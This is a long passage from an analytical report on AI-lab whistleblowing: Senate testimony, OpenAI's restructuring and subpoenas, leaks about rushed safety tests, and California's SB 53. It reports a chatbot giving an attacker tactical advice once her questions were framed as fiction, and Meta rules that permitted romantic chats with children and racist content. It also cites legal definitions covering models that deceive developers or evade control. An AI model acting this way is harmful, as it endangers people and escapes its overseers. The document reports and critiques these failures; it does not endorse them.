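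Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July. He pledged that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones, and repeated its promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research over several years, NDTV reported. The next day a company spokesperson made a broader claim, saying "We voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees back in May." The two statements cannot both be exactly right. Kwon's, which he made in writing to senators, matches the memo former employees had received.

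Grassley (2024) wrote to OpenAI on 1 August to ask for its revised agreements, a count of the SEC's investigations of the company since 2023, and every request in that period from an employee who wanted to give information to federal authorities, with OpenAI's decision on each. The last item concerned the claim that staff had needed the company's consent. His staff had already asked OpenAI for documents twice in July and had not received them, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by Press Herald (2024). CapEdge noted that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later pressed the company for more detail on its answers to the five senators, including on the new hotline.

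Senators can ask questions without suspecting a crime, so they are useful when a danger is legal. But a letter from individual senators has no legal force, so OpenAI could choose what to answer. The senators obtained in writing promises that the company had already made in public. In May 2025, Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

### Two insiders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard evidence from four people who had worked at OpenAI, Google or Meta, or had sat on OpenAI's board. One of them, William Saunders, had signed the June letter. He had resigned from OpenAI that February after three years of research on how people can understand and control advanced AI.

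*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) described long periods when weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let Saunders, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Saunders also warned that OpenAI's new model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI had published the o1 finding a few days earlier, but the security claim was new, and only an insider could have made it. He testified under oath, so he risked prosecution if he lied. But he was describing the company as it had been before he left, and senators had no independent way to check his account or find out whether OpenAI had since fixed the weaknesses.

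He explained more precisely than most critics how safety loses out. He said OpenAI would tell customers when a product would ship before deciding how much safety work to do. It was also reluctant to adopt security measures that slowed its researchers, because "maintaining research velocity" was a company goal.

Helen Toner served on OpenAI's non-profit board from 2021 until November 2023 and was one of the directors who removed Altman. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) wrote that the experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". According to Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, she gave two examples when Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked what she had in mind. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board that it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI staff had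 also worried that the company could not fully meet its safety commitments before launching GPT-4o, which it did a day before a rival Google event.

Journalists had already reported both episodes. Toner had seen far more of OpenAI from the boardroom than most former employees, but she stressed that she could say only what her confidentiality obligations allowed. The Senate therefore learned less about particular events from her than from Saunders, a member of technical staff. When Senator Josh Hawley read out Altman's earlier assurances to Congress about testing and outside review, Toner said the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but she had doubts about how much testing was enough and who decided.

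Both witnesses asked for legal protection that would apply even when no law had been broken. Saunders wanted it to cover suspected harm to society, and wanted a named government contact with the expertise to understand a report and the power to act on it. Toner said employees otherwise had to guess whether a problem was "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC's protections to apply, and Blumenthal accepted the point.

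### The fight over OpenAI's structure

In December 2024 OpenAI gave its former staff a much larger cause when it proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit that had controlled the business since OpenAI began raising money from investors would own shares in the new corporation but lose control. Elon Musk, who had helped to found OpenAI and now ran its competitor xAI, was already suing to stop the change.

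On 11 April 2025, 12 former employees asked the federal court for permission to file a friend-of-the-court brief, in which people outside a case offer the judge information or argument. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed the request for them. Four of the 12, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, had also signed the 2024 letter. The 12 argued that if the non-profit agreed to give up its controlling role, this "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

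The former employees could also explain how OpenAI had used the non-profit's control to recruit and reassure people like them. According to The Decoder, one of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of misleading staff, partly through the confidentiality terms. Before May 2024, anyone who had signed the old release would have risked their equity by saying this. OpenAI answered that its non-profit would remain in place and that it needed the new structure to raise money, according to Particle.news' *Former OpenAI Employees Back Musk's Lawsuit Against For-Profit Transition*.

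The judge refused to accept the brief because she found that it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions before her. She was deciding whether Musk's claims were legally sufficient to proceed, and at that stage a court assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The employees' main contribution was their inside knowledge of the facts, which was therefore of no use at that point.

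They had more success with state attorneys general. Later in April, a group that included former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers published an open letter called "Not For Private Gain". It asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, to stop the plan. Fortune reported that Hinton, Russell and Mitchell signed it, and that the group also sent it to OpenAI's non-profit board. OpenAI's non-profit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, and state attorneys general have the power to ensure that charities use their assets for their stated purpose. Unlike Musk, the attorneys general did not have to show that OpenAI had broken a promise to them personally.

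On 5 May 2025, less than two weeks after the letter appeared, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control. Its chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025, after Jennings said she would not object and Bonta reached a written understanding with the company. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the new corporation and the power to appoint and remove its directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

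The Safety and Security Committee became a committee of the Foundation's board, with authority to stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the corporation's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI also agreed to remain in California and to notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance.

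These terms come closer to a binding change than anything else former staff had helped to win, because public officials negotiated them and can go to court if OpenAI ignores them. But they have clear weaknesses. Almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so in most matters they supervise themselves. The old limit on investors' returns, which was meant to send any extraordinary profits to the non-profit, is gone.

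Most of the credit belongs to the attorneys general. In December 2024, Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI with questions and Jennings told the federal court that she was reviewing the plan, about four months before the former employees filed their brief or signed the open letter. The attorneys general also had leverage, because part of a huge investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on finishing the restructuring by the end of 2025, and OpenAI could hardly finish it safely while either official might sue. By comparison, a company can ignore an open letter with little consequence.

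Former staff were also only part of the opposition. Musk had sued and had offered to buy the non-profit's assets for $97.4 billion. Meta had written to Bonta to oppose the plan, and a coalition of Californian charities had been campaigning for months. OpenAI might well have kept non-profit control even if its former employees had said nothing. But they made it harder for the company to dismiss its opponents as business rivals, since several had given up, or been ready to give up, money to speak freely. They could also tell the attorneys general from experience that staff had taken the non-profit's control seriously. That may have affected how firmly the officials negotiated, though neither has said so.

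### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

OpenAI also used the Musk lawsuit against some of its critics. In April 2025 it countersued Musk, accusing him of a campaign of harassment. From that summer its lawyers subpoenaed non-profit groups that had criticised the company. NBC News counted at least seven, including Encode, a small group that campaigns for AI regulation, and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' conduct.

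Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made his subpoena public on 10 October 2025. A sheriff's deputy had delivered it to his home during dinner. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. It had also asked about his work on SB 53, the California AI safety law that Encode had supported and the governor had just signed. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked him to identify everyone he had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists, congressional offices and former employees.

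Kwon defended the subpoenas publicly. He said that Encode had filed its own brief on Musk's side of the case and that OpenAI was entitled to find out who funded such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Calvin replied that Musk had not funded Encode. Kwon's reason is legitimate in principle, since parties to a lawsuit routinely seek evidence from outsiders, and a secretly funded campaign would have been relevant to OpenAI's countersuit. It explains questions about money, but it is much harder to see how it explains the demands for messages about a state law and for a list of the reporters and former employees Johnston had spoken to.

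That list could also have helped OpenAI identify former employees who had broken confidentiality agreements by talking to advocacy groups, which are often easier to approach than newspapers. California protects journalists who refuse to name a source, but that protection does not extend to the staff of a campaign group. Even if OpenAI wanted only to learn about Musk, a current employee who read Calvin's account would have reason to hesitate before writing to an organisation like his.

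One of the strongest public objections to the subpoenas came from Achiam, who had criticised the "Right to Warn" letter 16 months earlier and was by then OpenAI's head of mission alignment. On the day Calvin published his account, Achiam wrote that he was speaking at possible risk to his whole career, and that the subpoenas did not "seem great". He warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He revealed nothing confidential and did not resign, so he stayed within the limits he had defended in 2024. Kwon did not retract his defence of the subpoenas.

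## What reporters found out about safety testing, 2024 to mid-2026

Reporters could publish details about the labs' safety practices that former staff had to leave out of their letters and court papers. Most came from unnamed current or recently departed staff. Some of the resulting stories led a company to change its conduct within days, but those about the testing of the most capable models had very little effect.

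### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20 per cent of "the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Fortune, 21 May 2024), Kahn reported that the team, which OpenAI had disbanded days earlier, had never received anything close to that. Half a dozen unnamed people familiar with its work told him that it got far less, through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not reply to his questions.

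These accounts matched Leike's public complaint that his team had been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, which cost Sutskever his influence, but one said it had existed from the start.

The promise was also vague. One source said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken the promise in May 2024, but disbanding the team left nobody with a claim to the rest. The promise also covered only the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so as the company bought more, keeping it in full would have given the team much less than 20 per cent of OpenAI's total computing power.

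Kwon's version of the promise to the five senators that July covered safety research in general, not only work on controlling superhuman AI. No figure for what the team had received emerged until April 2026, when the New Yorker put it at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was the first major model OpenAI put through its Preparedness Framework, a procedure for checking whether a model could help cause a catastrophe. In July, three people who feared retaliation if named told the Washington Post that safety staff had felt pressed to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Staff had expected the model to pass, but they objected that OpenAI had treated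 the tests as an afterthought.

OpenAI let a member of its preparedness team respond, also anonymously. He confirmed that the tests had taken one week, which he called "squeezed" but sufficient. He also described preparations that the critics had not mentioned. The team had rehearsed the tests for weeks and hired human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April the company's leaders had agreed to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already checked, if the tests turned up anything alarming.

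The fallback plan weakens the suggestion that the tests could not have affected the launch. It does less to show that the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews the results and recommends changes, could do its job properly, because the team had to warn the group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but would allow more time in future, without saying how much. Later in July the five senators asked OpenAI to let government experts test its next major model before release, and at the end of August the company signed a voluntary agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access. Talks had probably begun before the Post's story, so the story deserves at most a small part of the credit for the agreement.

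### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. The story relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had been given six months with GPT-4 and had found some of its worrying capabilities only after two months, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a news article reposted by JikGuard. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week, and one of them called the approach "a recipe for disaster".

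Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* relayed two more technical complaints. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models given extra training, for example on virology, to find out how much they could help a determined misuser. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the company was not doing this, "the public deserves to know". Other former staff objected that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", snapshots of a model taken before training ended. Further training can change what a model can do, so a clean result for a checkpoint does not fully cover the released model.

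OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it still evaluated models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". This reply is partly reasonable, because a program can run thousands of test questions overnight and testers who have examined one model know better where to look in the next. But automated tests cover only the problems their designers have thought of. It took two months to find problems in GPT-4, which suggests that some dangers emerge only when skilled people work with a model for a long time.

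Days after the story, OpenAI released o3, and METR wrote under its own name that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with simple tools. This supports the sources' claim that testing time was short, at least for one outside tester.

When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework, published that month. The update set no minimum testing period and allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must have been working on the update before the story appeared, so the story probably didn't affect it. According to the sources, the extra time promised after GPT-4o had still not been provided nine months later, and the public found out only because people leaked again.

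### Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to children

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters had stronger evidence, a copy of Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", more than 200 pages of rules for the staff and contractors who built and trained its chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, which carried the Reuters story, quotes a rule allowing chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Other rules allowed them to produce false medical information or a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

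Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It had removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters sent its questions and before the story appeared, almost certainly because of the questions. Andy Stone, a spokesman, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which is hard to reconcile with the list of people who had approved them. Meta declined to provide the new version, so readers could not check the correction.

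Reporters had already found Meta's chatbots flirting with teenagers, but a company can present a single conversation as a malfunction more easily than a written rule. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considered confidential documents of this kind some of the best available guides to how chatbots will behave. Horwitz had weaker evidence for why the rules were so loose. According to Common Dreams, two unnamed people told him that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for being too cautious and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on that claim.

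Within days, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and later that month 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about children's safety. At the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Meta and several rivals to hand over information about how their chatbots affect children. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

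Stone also told Reuters that Meta had not revised other passages the reporters had asked about, and the company had no comment on the passage about race.

### The ChatGPT account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school, and then herself. Ten days later, The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June because she had described gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it and banned the account. Like reporting on pre-release tests, this story about monitoring users raised the question of what a lab does when its own checks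 detect a danger.

The account of the staff debate came from unnamed people. OpenAI confirmed on the record that it had considered contacting the police, and said that the user's activity had not shown a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. It also said it had to weigh such risks against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, believed that the killings could have been prevented. This is uncertain, because the police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental-health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it.

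OpenAI had contacted the police after the shooting, before the Journal's story, but the story changed how politicians reacted. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company to Ottawa, where four ministers met its representatives on 24 February and left "disappointed". The Logic reported that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, said the government would make changes itself if they were not "forthcoming very quickly".

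Two days later O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy, sent the ministers a list of commitments. The company would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, get better at detecting banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds of its automated monitoring. She also disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public.

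O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made the most important change "several months ago". Reviewers no longer needed a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before they referred a case, and she wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. If the change was made that early, neither reporters nor ministers can take credit for it. But Global News reported in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* that the company did not say exactly when it had made the change, despite the outlet's repeated questions. The ministers' influence on the police contacts is clearer, because O'Leary wrote that OpenAI was setting them up at the ministers' request.

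In March Altman discussed further steps with Solomon, who said the company would apply its new standards to old cases. OpenAI did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*), but by September Solomon's office was saying that it had reviewed past cases. Altman apologised to the town in a letter in April (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). The province, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI.

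The Canadian government has also introduced a bill, C-34, that would require chatbot makers to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have a procedure for users in crisis. Parliament had not passed it by the end of September 2026, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). If it passes, it will bind OpenAI in Canada. But Solomon said in February that several AI bills were already in preparation, so the Journal's reporting cannot fully account for the bill.

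### The memos about Altman

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It drew on memos compiled by colleagues, including Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and Sutskever. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Farrow and Marantz also reported that the law firm's review of Altman's dismissal never produced a written report.

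Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". He remained chief executive, and OpenAI is not known to have changed any policy because of the article.

### Which stories moved a company

The exit agreements belong in the comparison too, since Vox's reports on them brought the quickest reversal of all.

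| Story | Main evidence | Officials who took it up | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, May 2024 | Contracts and e-mails | None before OpenAI gave way | Dropped the terms and released most former staff |
| Superalignment's computing power, May 2024 | Six unnamed people | Five senators, by letter | Repeated the promise in a broader form |
| GPT-4o's testing, July 2024 | Three unnamed people; OpenAI confirmed the single week | Five senators, by letter | Promised more time; agreed to early access for government testers |
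| Testing cut to days, April 2025 | Eight unnamed people | None | Nothing that can be traced to the story |
| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | The document, which Meta confirmed | A senator, state attorneys general and a federal agency | Removed some passages; later restricted teenagers' access |
| The Tumbler Ridge account, February 2026 | Unnamed people; OpenAI confirmed the main facts | Canadian ministers | Set up police contacts and promised better detection |
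| The Altman memos, April 2026 | Internal memos | None | Nothing announced |

Leaked documents helped with Meta, as they had with the exit agreements, but they are neither necessary nor sufficient for a story to bring change. The Altman memos led to no visible change, while the Tumbler Ridge story relied on unnamed people and brought commitments in less than a week. In that case OpenAI's confirmation served the same purpose as a document, because it left no doubt that staff had seen the warning signs. Undisputed facts are not enough on their own, however. OpenAI also confirmed that it had tested GPT-4o in a week, and that story led mainly to a promise.

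A better explanation is that companies conceded more when the public could easily see the harm. The clearest concessions were over pay that employees had already earned, chatbots that flirted with children, and a warning that never reached the police. Readers could judge these without knowing what a safety evaluation is. In the two stories about testing, nobody had been hurt, and readers had to imagine a danger that a longer test might have found. The passage on race in Meta's rules is a counterexample, because anyone can see what is wrong with it and Meta left it in place.

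No official took up the passage on race, whereas senators and state attorneys general of both parties were already pursuing technology companies over children's safety. Attention from officials also matters less than their power to act. Canadian ministers, whose government could put a bill before Parliament, got specific commitments within two days of a meeting. American senators writing on their own behalf mostly got promises that OpenAI had already made. The pressure over the exit agreements came from OpenAI's own employees before any official acted.

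The difficulty of making each change complicates all three explanations. A company can easily release former staff from a contract, delete a paragraph or appoint a contact for the police, but longer tests would delay every product while rivals released theirs. Seven cases are too few to separate this effect from that of public anger, especially since the stories that were easiest to understand were also about the problems that were easiest to fix. Most plausibly, a company gives way when the harm is simple and someone it cannot ignore takes up the complaint, and documents mainly speed this up. Nobody with that influence took up the stories about testing. Safety staff were leaving OpenAI, and no American regulator was responsible for deciding how long a test should take.

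### Unnamed sources, access and missing context

Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Readers therefore could not tell how much each source had seen or whether they had a personal stake in the story. Members of a disbanded team, for example, have a reason to think it deserved more chips. Reporters can partly compensate by finding several sources and publishing their disagreements, as Kahn did. Companies use anonymity as well, and the most detailed defence of the GPT-4o tests came from an unnamed employee.

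The labs also decide what reporters can check afterwards. Meta kept its revised rules private, and OpenAI gave only a vague date for its new referral criteria. Even insiders may not know whether their lab has kept a promise. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety work was compartmentalized and said, "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

The labs complain that such stories lack context. OpenAI made essentially this complaint about the coverage of GPT-4o and o3, and it has some merit. The number of days spent on testing is a crude measure of scrutiny, and a source on one team may not know what another team has tested. *Financial Times* readers who compared days of testing for o3 with six months for GPT-4 were also comparing different kinds of model and different testing tools.

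But the companies had most of the missing context. OpenAI could have published how many hours people spent on each test, which version of the model they used and what share of its chips went to safety research. The preparedness employee's account made the Post's story fuller and fairer to the company. Fortune got no reply, so it had no defence to include.

### Publishers with a stake in the labs

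Many news organisations now do business with the companies they cover. From 2023 OpenAI paid publishers for the right to train its models on their articles or to quote them in ChatGPT with a link. The Financial Times signed in April 2024. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, announced its deal on 22 May, the day Piper's second report on the exit agreements came out. The Journal valued the deal at more than $250 million over five years. Vox Media, Piper's employer, followed a week later. Condé Nast, which owns the New Yorker, signed that August and the Washington Post in April 2025. Reuters has licensed its news to Meta since October 2024.

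These deals have not stopped critical reporting. The Financial Times published its story on testing a year after signing, Reuters exposed Meta's rules ten months after its deal, and the Journal and the New Yorker published their stories more than a year and a half after their deals. Vox Media's journalists complained through their union that management had told them about the OpenAI deal without warning, which suggests that the business side had not involved the newsroom. This evidence is incomplete because nobody can count the stories that editors chose not to pursue. The risk of editors avoiding critical stories is probably greatest at smaller publishers, where a renewal could decide whether they can afford investigative reporters.

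The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles without permission. OpenAI argues that training on public material is fair use, an exception in US copyright law. The lawsuit gives the newspaper a financial interest in a case against a company it reports on, which it discloses in its articles. In 2025 the Times also licensed its articles to Amazon, a large investor in OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Insiders have still kept talking to its reporters, including about the warnings that preceded the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

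OpenAI has used the Times's copyright case to question the newspaper's motives. When a magistrate judge ordered the company in late 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, OpenAI publicly accused the Times of invading ChatGPT users' privacy. The judge ordered the handover for the copyright claim, and Times reporters cannot use the conversations for stories.

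The Center for Investigative Reporting, which publishes Mother Jones, also sued OpenAI in June 2024. In September 2026, Mother Jones quoted what it described as the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations with ChatGPT. According to the magazine, the chatbot had given her tactical advice and explained how to avoid detection by presenting her questions as fiction. CityNews' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) reported that the magazine did not disclose its sources and that OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

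Solomon's office said the minister had not known about these particular conversations, although he had been dealing with OpenAI since February. The next day British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, who was running in a provincial election, asked for changes to the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held to account. Readers cannot check the quotations, but the people suing OpenAI for negligence may be able to, because they can ask a court to order the company to produce the conversations.

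## State laws and company policies for AI whistleblowers

The employees who told reporters about rushed safety tests could have lost their jobs for it, because US law protects reports to officials and managers but not leaks to newspapers. California's legislature tried to make reporting to officials and managers safer with a 2024 bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and a narrower 2025 bill, which he signed. The labs also rewrote their policies on raising concerns, partly under pressure from campaigners.

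### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. The first, SB 1047, would mainly have required developers of the largest models to guard against disasters. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024), an Assembly committee recommended expanding its whistleblower clauses in June 2024, shortly after the "Right to Warn" letter and Vox's reports on OpenAI's exit agreements. The former OpenAI staff probably influenced the committee, though the timing is the main evidence for this.

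The bill would have let employees tell the state attorney general or labor commissioner about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and barred companies from using contracts to stop them. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, it would have protected almost everyone who worked on AI development, including contractors, advisers and board members.

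Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 after heavy lobbying by the industry. He said he objected to the bill singling out the largest models whatever their use, not to its whistleblower protections. He then asked a panel of AI experts for advice, and in June 2025 the panel recommended whistleblower protections for all employees, contractors and third parties.

Early drafts of Wiener's second bill, SB 53, protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer who blew the whistle. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited this protection to employees in certain safety roles. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that companies had warned of bad publicity and leaked trade secrets if too many people were protected. Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his staff did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had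 asked for the changes. Another change strengthened the bill. An earlier draft set the threshold for a catastrophe at 100 people harmed, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, and the final law lowered it to 50.

### Who may report what under SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. The whistleblower clauses apply to any "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Companies rarely publish their computing totals, so LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (January 2026) identified only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information,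 and only OpenAI as a large one, though others very probably qualified.

The law gives "covered employees" the most protection. They are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", such as the theft of a model that leads to injury or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of a safety team, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide. It leaves out contractors, whom labs often hire to test models, and does not mention former employees.

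Covered employees may report a breach of SB 53. They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. In both cases they need only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows such a breach or danger, so they keep their protection if they make an honest and reasonable mistake.

Other employees can still report breaches of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5. The new law turned several voluntary safety promises into legal duties. A large developer must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Any frontier developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and none may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Skipping a promised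 test, which before 2026 would only have broken a promise, is now a breach of law that an employee can report if the test is in the lab's published framework.

Companies write their own safety frameworks, so employees at a lab that promises less have fewer possible violations to report. In April 2025, testers complained that they had only days to examine OpenAI's models. They would have had trouble showing a breach of the framework OpenAI published that month, because it set no minimum testing period.

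### The catastrophic threshold

A catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material". It must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
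- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that people could find in similar form elsewhere. LawAI points out that an attack directed by a human does not count, however large, unless it involves one of the listed weapons. Deaths that a model causes one at a time do not count either, even if there are hundreds. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover a significant danger to a single person.

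Much of what OpenAI and Meta staff had told reporters would therefore not qualify, including Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children and OpenAI's decision not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Even if she could prove retaliation, SB 53 would not help her unless her concerns also involved a breach of law.

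Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical lab, which misstates the results of its cyberattack tests, would be easier to report. The danger alone would not be reportable, because the possible damage is tens of millions of dollars, far below the $1 billion threshold. But any employee could report the false statement to the attorney general if it concerned the lab's compliance with its own framework.

A covered employee may warn of a catastrophic risk before anything has happened, and any employee may report a breach that has harmed nobody. The Public Press overstated the law's weakness when it concluded that, apart from predictions of mass casualties or a billion-dollar loss, staff could report a safety problem only after someone had been hurt. The statute defines most "critical safety incidents" by past injuries, but that definition mainly determines which employees it covers and what companies must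 report. The threshold for catastrophic risk is the more serious problem, because an employee has to estimate the scale of an unprecedented accident before knowing whether the law applies. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said this would take "a crystal ball".

### Recipients, contracts and remedies

SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, a "federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Covered employees may also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The list does not include journalists or third-party evaluators. Luskin (2025), in *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, found it unclear whether Congress counts as a federal authority. If it doesn't, an employee who reported a catastrophic risk to a senator before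 any law was broken would have no protection under SB 53.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person monthly on its investigation and share reports and responses at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. This would address a complaint from the former OpenAI staff that concerns stopped at managers who had a reason to ignore them. But an employee needs only good faith to use the channel and reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated.

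Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not adopt any policy or contract that prevents covered employees from making these protected reports. It must also tell them about their rights, either with a notice at work or in writing every year. This rule on contracts would have changed little about OpenAI's old exit agreement, because the agreement already allowed reports to government agencies and SB 53 does not address its ban on public criticism.

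The remedies are stronger. An employee who sues need only show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps in the common case where an employer says it dismissed a critic for another reason. A judge can order temporary relief before the case is decided and must consider whether the punishment would frighten colleagues into silence. The order stays in force if the company appeals, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees.

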